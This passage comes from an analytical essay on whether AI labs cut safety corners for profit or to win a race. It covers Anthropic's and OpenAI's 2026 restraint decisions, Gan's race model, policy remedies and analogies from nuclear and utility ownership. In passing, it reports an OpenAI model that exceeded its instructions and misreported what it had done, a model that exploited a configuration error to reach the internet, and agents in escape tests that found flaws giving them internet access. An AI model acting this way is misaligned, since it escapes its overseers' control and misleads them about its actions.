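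Anthropic's policy is probably the clearest evidence of racing in any of these cases, because it includes a condition about rivals. It also fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team with a large lead can be careful without losing the race. But the policy doesn't show why Anthropic wants to lead. Anthropic could be afraid of losing customers, or of leaving the most powerful AI to a company it considers less responsible.

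*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Amodei defends Anthropic's policy change as necessary for flexibility. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed the new policy among nine criticisms of the company. Calvin's list also includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". On that view, Anthropic must be among the leading labs to achieve its mission, so it would have to race even if it didn't care about money.

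In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that other labs will copy Anthropic's safety practices, and concedes that this "still works to some extent" when Anthropic isn't the leader, though less powerfully. If so, losing the lead would weaken Anthropic's influence on safety without ending it. That makes it harder to justify continuing without adequate safeguards just to keep up.

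### What restraint has cost the labs

In the same essay, published in November 2026, Amodei claims that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. As support, he links to his reply to Calvin on X. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the reply lists nine decisions that Amodei says hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. The table includes three of them, along with later decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI.

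| Decision in force in 2026 | Immediate cost in revenue | Cost in rank |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic keeps its Mythos models from general sale, February to June** | About four months of sales to most customers | Probably small, if it could use the models in its own research |
| **Anthropic blocks many questions about biology** | Some customers in biomedical science | Small |
| **Anthropic refuses companies under Chinese control** | Those companies' business | None, and it may slow rivals |
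| **OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September to October** | Small | 11 days |
| **OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September** | A few weeks' sales of an improved model | Small, since it keeps the model for further training |
| **Anthropic delays its next model's initial training, November to January** | Small | At least six weeks, less whatever other research recovers |

Mythos is the most persuasive example on Amodei's list. Anthropic had the first Mythos model in February, but until June it offered the models only to a small group of partners working on defence against cyberattacks. Seeking quick revenue and racing for customers would both have been reasons to sell them to everyone. Most of the harm from an early release would have fallen on companies that criminals attacked, so the decision suggests that Anthropic gave some weight to harm to others, which a lab interested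 only in money or rank would have ignored.

Amodei thinks the delay cost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Some other evidence suggests that such leads are short. Constantin reports that Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. If no other rival had caught up sooner, the delay cut the time Anthropic could sell this ability to the public without close competition from about eight months to about four. But this comparison covers only one skill, and the information about both models comes from Anthropic.

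Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to wait. An attack that investigators traced to Mythos could have led to lawsuits, or to rules that hurt Anthropic's business. A model that a company considers too dangerous to sell also gets a lot of attention. Amodei doesn't put a figure on the lost sales, so outsiders can't compare them with these benefits. The blogger thezvi accepts that the decisions on the list were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to make them.

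Amodei says that Anthropic's filters, which are meant to stop people from making biological weapons, also block many harmless requests, and that competitors use this against Anthropic with customers. A lab that wanted only to please its customers would loosen the filters, so they are good evidence that money isn't Anthropic's only aim, if Amodei's account is accurate.

Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control is harder to interpret. It costs the company money, so a desire for revenue alone doesn't explain it. But Amodei's stated reason is to avoid helping China's military and intelligence services, and Anthropic also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. A lab that wanted democratic countries to win a race with China would do both. Giving up revenue can therefore be part of a race between countries, and doesn't always show that a lab has chosen to slow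 down.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it would not release the update. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had exceeded its instructions and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

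OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety failures on the same day that Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, and shortly before OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. If racing were OpenAI's only motive, it would have launched the model. The decision is therefore evidence against the idea that labs always release whatever they have when a rival launches something.

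OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 is weaker evidence that the company put safety ahead of profit. Businesses won't want an assistant that takes unauthorised actions and then gives a false account of them. The faults that kept GPT-6.1 from release would have hurt paying customers, so even a company that cared only about money might have shelved it. OpenAI also had legal reasons for caution. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

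OpenAI also gave up little. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new model to sell, and it planned to use GPT-6.1 as the starting point for later models. A lab whose only competitive product had failed its tests would have faced a much harder choice.

OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the release came on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and OpenAI said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described the new models as "a new standard for professional work".

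A racing lab might have chosen the date to take attention from Anthropic just before its listing, while a lab that only wanted revenue would have released the model as soon as it was ready. The date fits both explanations unless OpenAI moved it, and nothing in the announcement or the coverage shows that it did. If OpenAI had rushed its tests to finish before the listing, that would have been a clear example of a lab taking a shortcut because of a rival's schedule.

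### Pauses in training

A lab that holds back a finished model mainly loses sales, whereas a lab that pauses training mainly falls behind its competitors. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after fixing the flaws.

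OpenAI's 11-day pause after an incident shows that it won't take some risks to stay ahead. If racing had been its only motive, we would expect no pause, or a shorter one. But the pause doesn't show whether OpenAI was more worried about the public or about its own losses, because continuing would have been risky for business too. OpenAI was already informing more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another break-in could have driven away customers and led to stricter regulation.

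Anthropic's delay is more informative because no incident forced it. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, from November to January for its next model. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial in a race" where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

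Whether six weeks is a long delay depends on how much speed matters. In Gan's model, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so a six-week delay would lower those odds by about 10%. The research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, a six-week delay could lose as much progress as a delay of about three months would have a year earlier.

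UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its six-week pause, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the delay. But Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to security, monitoring and similar work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. These transfers could slow its progress for longer than the pause.

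Anthropic can go on selling its existing models while it delays training a new one, so a desire for quick revenue gives it little reason to avoid such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that the company released new Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. A lab that cared only about its rank in the next few months would not have delayed training, but one that planned further ahead might have, because one purpose of the delay was to protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, so better security also protects Anthropic's lead and its future income.

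The post also asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know the delay was real, since nobody else saw the original schedule. But it mentions some evidence that Amodei didn't invent the delay for his essay. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month. It listed this as a risk and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

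A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the prospectus supports Amodei's claim better than another essay would. But companies have good reason to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, even if it probably won't, so the prospectus is stronger evidence that Anthropic delayed something than that the delay cost it much.

The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the essay is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. WPXI reports that the shares rose by 15.9%, whereas one might have expected them to fall if the delay had been a serious commercial sacrifice. But Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

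Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve the abilities of later models. The delay could lower Anthropic's rank among AI labs, with almost no loss of revenue. But the rule doesn't apply to safety work, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. The rule would be much better evidence of restraint if someone outside the company kept a log of what it used each new model for.

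Anthropic's two largest acts of restraint also fit its February policy. It held back Mythos when, by Amodei's account, it had a lead of several months. Two months before the November delay, one of its critics described it as winning the race. Anthropic may be willing to slow down mainly when it is far enough ahead. Two cases are too few to establish this, and nobody knows whether it would have done the same from third place.

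### Whether the labs mean what they say

Much of the evidence about costs and reasons comes from people who benefit if others believe it. A lab can gain from describing AI as dangerous if this leads to rules its competitors find harder to meet. It can also gain from describing competition as unavoidable, because taking a shortcut under pressure from rivals sounds more forgivable than taking one for money.

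Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the writings of technology executives, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. This doesn't show that Amodei put money before his mission, since a lab racing to build AI responsibly before others build it carelessly would want the money too. Delaying the listing might not have shown much either. OpenAI has postponed its own until 2027, and Hindustan Times had earlier reported that some sceptics thought both labs had financial reasons to wait. Karpf's stronger point is that even if Amodei is sincere, people should ask whether a rule he proposes would protect the public or mostly burden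 his competitors.

Max von Thun, the director of Open Markets Institute Europe, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the labs' views about safety are "very genuinely held", but that the companies are vulnerable to cheaper competitors and shouldn't be allowed to form "a safety cartel". In the same article, Kristy Loke of King's College London calls the timing of the labs' appeals for a slowdown suspicious. The appeals came as Chinese developers were offering models that anyone could download and run at lower cost. She thinks the labs have both safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety".

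These arguments are about who should write the rules. They don't show that the danger is invented, and neither von Thun nor Loke claims it is. They also don't separate profit-seeking from racing, because a lab losing customers to a cheaper rival could be worried about its income, its rank or both.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) answers the more extreme accusation that the labs talk about catastrophe to raise their share prices, distract people from other harms or persuade governments to exclude competitors. He argues that the warnings are older than the companies. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke publicly about the danger of an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate.

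Alexander adds that many people with no company to promote are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He also cites the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, though Hinton is a less independent example because he worked at Google until 2023.

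This is a good answer to the claim that the labs made up the danger, since people rarely invent a belief to sell a product they won't have for another decade. But it doesn't answer Karpf, because someone who has feared a race since 2017 can still make particular decisions for commercial reasons, or sincerely propose a rule that happens to suit their company. How long someone has held a belief also doesn't show how much money they would give up for it.

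The money people have given up or risked is better evidence of their motives than what they say. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he could have lost $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September. Drake Thomas, who still works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" to improve humanity's chances by 1%, according to Hindustan Times. He may well mean it, but the choices Kokotajlo and Coxon made are strong evidence that they were sincere. Those choices are much weaker evidence about the executives who stayed.

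Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI followed. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Keeping technical secrets helps a lab make money and stay ahead of its rivals, so the shortfall is evidence that these interests limit how much access the labs will give, but it doesn't show which interest matters more.

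An older account shows that even a witness can find it hard to separate the motives. In 2017, Amodei hired Page Hedley to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, according to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes. Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of labs might prevent an arms race. Years later, Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Brockman may have wanted the money in order to win, or hoped to get rich by winning, and either motive would explain both questions.

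## What remains when only one of the two causes is removed

Governments and owners can change who owns a lab, who pays for its mistakes or how much it gains by being early, even though they cannot remove an executive's desire for money. Each of these changes removes some of the pressure to take safety shortcuts but not all of it, so each also tests how far profit-seeking and racing can be separated in practice.

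The table compares six remedies. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model of three labs, which is 75% if the labs race freely. Some of these figures are Gan's own results, and the others come from applying his formula and assuming the remedy works perfectly.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-profit or public ownership** | The owners' claim to the profits | Rivals, and prizes such as prestige or a mission | 75%, if the labs want to win as much as before |
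| **Merger into one firm** | Racing between the labs, and their disregard for each other's losses | The desire for money, harm to the public, foreign rivals | 6% |
| **Equal sharing of the winner's gains** | The financial prize | The desire for money, other prizes, disregard for others' losses | 12% |
| **Liability for the other labs' losses** | Disregard for those losses | The desire for money, the race | 33% |
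| **A common rule on pace** | The chance to get ahead by going faster | The desire for money, foreign rivals, a reason to cheat | 6% |
| **Immediate publication of findings** | The chance to get ahead by knowing more | The desire for money, foreign rivals | 6% |

Only the change of ownership changes what the lab wants. The other five leave its desire for money alone and change what it has to do to make money. In the model, all five do better than a change of ownership, partly because every lab spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety, so a single firm can't save money by testing less, as Pacific Gas and Electric did with its pipelines. The single firm's 6% also assumes that it weighs only its own losses from a catastrophe. If it counted the public's losses too, it would go even more slowly.

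Unlike the other remedies, liability depends on the profit motive. The threat of damages deters a company because the company wants to keep its money, so making a lab indifferent to money would weaken the effect of making it liable for the harm it causes.

### Sharing the prize or merging the labs

A *windfall clause* is a lab's promise to share its profits widely if they become enormous. Its effect on the race depends on who receives the money.

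In Gan's model, the prize is half of everything the labs have at stake. If the winner had to share half of the prize equally among all three labs, only a quarter of the total would depend on winning. The labs' capability research would then fall to about 8% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%.

If the winner instead gave half of the prize to the public, the rest would still be a third of what the labs had at stake. Their hurdle for accepting another month of delay would be about 5.8%, compared with 4.5% if they shared the money among themselves. Sharing with the losers slows the labs more because a lab that expects a payment even if it loses the race has more to lose in a catastrophe. The public would presumably prefer to have the money, so the fairest version of the clause may not slow the race most.

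A windfall clause also affects only profits above its threshold. A lab that rushes a launch to win next year's customers may have profits far below that threshold.

Fewer labs would also mean less racing in Gan's model. With two labs instead of three, each uses 11% of its computing power for research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, each uses 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%.

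These figures support mergers less strongly than they seem to. Gan removes a lab together with its chips, whereas a merged company would keep both labs' chips and might use them to go faster. He also assumes at first that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, the pressure on each lab peaks at three labs and falls slightly with a fourth, although the total danger still rises in the cases he calculates.

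### A limit on pace, and restraint by one lab

A common rule on pace is the most direct way to end a race without removing the profit motive, because it only stops labs from seeking profit by getting ahead. In Gan's model, the labs' best common rule stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. Research falls to 0.06% of computing power, which frees most of the rest for customers.

A government would probably not allow so long a delay, so Gan also calculates the best rule that delays arrival by no more than a year. Under this rule, the labs spend 7.7% of their computing power on research and take 30 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 47%. This rule achieves about two fifths of the slower rule's reduction in that chance.

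The rule has to bind every lab. The next table shows what happens if only one of the three slows down.

| Research share of the lab that slows down | Its rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three slowed down as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each row, one lab's restraint reduces the chance of catastrophe by less than a third as much as the same limit would if it applied to every lab. Most of that reduction comes directly from having one fewer dangerous lab. If a lab slowed to 0.06% and its rivals did not react, the chance of catastrophe would still fall to about 61%, so the rivals' caution accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points.

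The rivals have some reason to slow down, because their odds of winning have improved and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But each also has only one serious competitor left, so a month's lead changes its odds more than before, which is a reason to speed up. Gan finds that the size of the prize determines which effect is stronger. With three labs, if the prize is worth less than three times a lab's existing business, the rivals speed up in response to a small act of restraint.

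This suggests that Anthropic's six-week training delay would do little by itself to slow OpenAI or Google. But the model doesn't account for one lab persuading or embarrassing the others, or showing them that a precaution is less of a burden than they feared. Amodei hopes to influence other labs in this way, so Gan's calculation can't show whether he will succeed.

A voluntary agreement to adopt the common pace would probably fail. Once all three labs had slowed, each would gain by secretly speeding up, because being ahead would be worth as much as before. Gan cites a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. A common rule would therefore need inspectors who could detect a cheating lab before it got far ahead.

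A limit on research also wouldn't stop every shortcut. In Choi and colleagues' model of a single developer, the firm skips a test to start selling a finished product sooner. It could still do that under a limit on how fast it trains, so a government that also worried about skipped tests would need a rule about testing.

### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, publication ends the race because it lets labs that are behind catch up. If all three labs publish every discovery about making AI more capable as soon as they make it, they work from the same knowledge and arrive at the same time, so none of them can get ahead by doing more research.

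Publication also makes each lab face the full danger of its own research. A lab that speeds up adds to the danger only at its own frontier when models are separate, but when findings are shared, its discoveries speed up all three labs, so its own progress and the danger to the industry increase together. Each lab therefore makes the trade-off that the three would choose jointly, and total research falls to the level a common rule would set.

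Gan gives three reasons why real publication falls short of this. First, labs may publish late. In his model, a three-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.25, so a lab that publishes its findings three months late still has a reason to race. Second, labs can publish some results and keep the best ones private. Third, foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish, which his model doesn't account for.

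People could also misuse published findings. Gan treats catastrophe as a developer's loss of control, so his calculation leaves out outsiders who use a lab's methods to build something harmful. For some capabilities, this danger might justify keeping the findings secret even if publishing them ended the race.

The proposal differs from letting auditors see how a lab uses its computers. Auditors may learn how much the lab spends on safety, but the audit doesn't help rivals catch up, so the lab keeps its lead and still has a reason to race.

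### Why labs might answer a safety rule by speeding up

A government could require more safety work instead of limiting speed. Gan tests this by making all three labs devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%. They respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, whereas the same safety share combined with a common pace would lower it to about 4%.

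The labs speed up because the extra safety work makes their research less dangerous. Delaying another month now prevents less harm than before, while finishing a month earlier is still as advantageous. Drivers with better brakes might go faster for the same reason.

Better safety research has a similar effect. If labs learned 25% more from each month of it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if they kept the same pace. But the labs raise capability research to 61% of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tries, the faster pace cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit. The safety work is still worth doing, but it reduces the risk less than its designers would expect.

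In this part of the model, labs that spend 25% of their computing power on safety and 75% on research have none left for customers. This does not count against them, because Gan leaves customer revenue out of what they are trying to maximise. A real lab that needed that revenue would have to keep some chips for its customers, so its desire for money could limit how far it sped up. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much labs that depend on sales would speed up, though less so for a lab with a rich parent company or patient investors.

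Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

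The Accord is voluntary and includes no penalties. It doesn't limit how fast the labs develop AI, so Gan expects it won't slow them. Each lab would still gain as much by getting ahead. The text mentions that the four layers could become law, but Gan points out that this would make the audits compulsory and still let each lab choose its own speed.

His conclusion depends on treating speed and safety checks as separate. An audit takes time, and a lab that won't release a model until its auditor is satisfied may have to slow down. If the auditors were strict and every lab waited for them, the Accord could work partly as a common rule. But the companies choose how to carry out a voluntary commitment, and the Accord doesn't require them to publish the auditors' findings, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether any lab had waited.

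The companies might also hesitate to go further because competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law. Gan reports that the law firm Crowell & Moring thought even the regular meetings might raise antitrust concerns. He distinguishes agreements about safety or the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, but he doesn't claim to show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

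### Does removing private profit make organisations more careful?

AI labs provide little evidence of how a change of ownership affects risk-taking, because few public bodies build the most capable models. Power plants, hospitals and water companies provide more, because public and private owners run similar facilities under the same safety rules.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied what happened when the profit motive became stronger. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the nuclear reactors in the United States to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices. Critics feared that these owners would neglect safety to save money.

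Hausman compared reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. This design removes the effects of changes common to all reactors over the period, such as better technology, and she also adjusted for plant size and type. She measured unplanned shutdowns and other sudden changes in power, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' radiation exposure. All of these fell at the reactors that were sold. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but there was no sign that safety had got worse. Other economists found that the same sales raised the plants' electricity generation by 10 percentage points.

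Hausman's explanation is that the new owners had more to lose from an accident. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so it earns a lot each day it operates and nothing while it is shut. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers lost less from a shutdown. If she is right, the new owners looked after their plants to make money.

*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) later corrected several problems with the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. It is safer to conclude that the sales did not noticeably harm safety than that they improved it.

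Hausman also acknowledges limits to the result. Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so she assumed that plants with fewer small failures were also less likely to have a large one. Her explanation depends on a regulator having the power to close an unsafe plant, because otherwise an owner could keep earning while neglecting repairs. An owner who expected to close a plant soon would also have less reason to maintain it.

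The study compares owners who lost a lot of money when a plant was shut with owners who lost less. It doesn't compare owners who sought profit with owners who didn't, since the utilities that sold their reactors generally had shareholders too. It suggests that a profit-seeking AI lab might be more careful if a regulator could stop it from selling a model until it had fixed a fault. It is much weaker evidence about how a lab would treat a fault that no one would notice until it caused a catastrophe.

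The comparison between public and private owners comes from *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016). It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals subject to the Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2011, and 4,277 water utilities subject to the Safe Drinking Water Act between 2010 and 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

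After adjusting for features such as a facility's size and the poverty of the surrounding county, Konisky and Teodoro found that the public facilities broke the rules more often:

| | Difference at public facilities, relative to the average |
|---|---|
| **Any breach of the Clean Air Act** | 9% more likely |
| **High-priority breach of the Clean Air Act** | 20% more likely |
| **Health violations at water utilities** | 14% more |
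| **Monitoring violations at water utilities** | 29% more |

The differences for air pollution are small in absolute terms, at about one percentage point each, and they weren't statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility instead of only power plants and hospitals. The result for water monitoring is stronger and more relevant to AI. Most monitoring violations happen because staff fail to take samples on time, analyse them properly or report the results. These tests, like AI labs' evaluations, check whether a product is safe. Public utilities missed more of them than private utilities did, even though they have no shareholders or rivals.

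Konisky and Teodoro attribute this to how utilities pay for compliance. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes, and voters may punish the politicians for it. The manager is therefore under pressure to save money even though nobody will keep the savings as profit.

Penalties also worry public managers less. A fine on a city's water department takes money from the people the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator can hardly put the department out of business. In the data, public power plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act were about 20% less likely to receive a fine than private ones. Public water utilities were also slightly less likely to face formal enforcement, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

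The comparison is limited because governments often run the hospitals and water systems that no company wants, and the adjustments may not capture everything that makes these facilities harder to manage. Konisky warned against treating the study as a simple argument for privatisation. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), he suggested that public agencies might instead need stronger incentives and more help to comply.

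Neither study involves a race, so they can't show how a non-profit lab would behave if it had rivals. But they are evidence against the idea that a lab would stop taking shortcuts once nobody could profit from them. Its managers would still have to work within a budget, and a regulator would have lost one of the main ways to influence them.

### A single government project

If a government took over the leading labs and ran them as one project, it would end the owners' profits and the race between domestic companies, but not the rivalry with other states.

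The best argument for a single national project is that it could use the country's whole lead. Suppose three American labs are all about a year ahead of any foreign rival but only a month apart. A lab that pauses for two months to fix a safety problem loses its place to another American lab, so each can wait only a few weeks. A single project could wait for nearly a year and still be first. It would also have no investors asking for a launch, and its staff could share everything they learned about safety.

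A 12-month delay may not be enough. In Gan's model, the best use of that time still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, and the foreign rival would have caught up by the end. A government that wanted to keep part of its lead would have to end the delay sooner. The argument also assumes the government would choose to use its lead for safety, when it might prefer to extend it.

Whether a national project would wait depends on how much its government wanted to win. Gan's formula gives a rough estimate for two national projects in place of the three companies, with everything else unchanged. If the prize were worth three times what each country would keep in any case, as it is for each of the labs, each project's hurdle would be 5%. If winning were almost all that mattered to both countries, the hurdle would be 8%. The figure for the three racing companies is 8.3%, so two governments that each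 saw the race as a matter of survival would be almost as reckless as three companies competing for a market.

Rendall and colleagues describe an argument that the first state to build superintelligence could use it to dominate all the others. Governments may well believe this, and if they do, coming second would seem far worse to them than losing a market would to a company. Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that any country would gain by racing, though, and warn that the United States could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI.

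A national project could also lead other states to race harder. Rendall and colleagues point out that planes and missiles are easier to count than AI, and that assessments of what AI can do are often wrong. A foreign government that saw the United States merge its labs into a secret project would have to guess how far ahead they were. It might assume the worst, even if the United States had merged them to slow down.

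Espionage could have the opposite effect. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think that spies would quickly erase any lead. If so, a state would gain little by being first, much as a lab gains little when everyone publishes their findings. But a government that feared spies would probably become more secretive, which would make it harder for the other side to verify any agreement to slow down.

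The project would also have to police itself. Konisky and Teodoro describe how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, came into conflict with the Endangered Species Act while building the Tellico Dam. It lost in court, but Congress then exempted the dam. A project that the president considered vital to national security could probably get exemptions more easily. If the government hired companies to do the work, their shareholders would still profit. The astronauts and the cosmonaut who died in 1967 were all working for governments that wanted to reach the Moon first.

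The response to Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026 suggests what the two governments think is at stake. Donald Trump rejected the idea within days. Rendall and colleagues quote him saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promising that the United States would stay ahead of China. He was speaking for a government rather than a lab with shares to sell, although an American lead would also make American companies richer.

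Rivalry between states also gives companies a patriotic reason to ask for fewer restrictions. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had written in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He may believe that this is good for the country, but it would also be good for Meta. Ending private profit might therefore weaken the political pressure for a national race, though states would still have something to gain by winning it.

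China's state-run Global Times treated the proposal as part of the race, calling it an attempt to "uphold Washington’s monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", according to the newsletter writer Alberto. A newspaper's accusation doesn't establish China's negotiating position or show that China intends to race to superintelligence. But the complaint has some logic, because Amodei had presented his plan as a way to slow down without giving up the American lead, which appeals only to the side that is ahead.

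In Gan's model, a common rule favors none of the three labs because they all start even. But if one country is a year ahead of another, a rule that holds both to the same pace preserves its lead. The country behind then has a reason to refuse the rule, unless it fears a catastrophe more than coming second. A promise to share the gains might make the rule more acceptable, for the same reason that sharing the prize slows the labs, but no court could make the winner keep it. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might one day help countries make commitments they can't break, though that would come too late to stop the race to build it.
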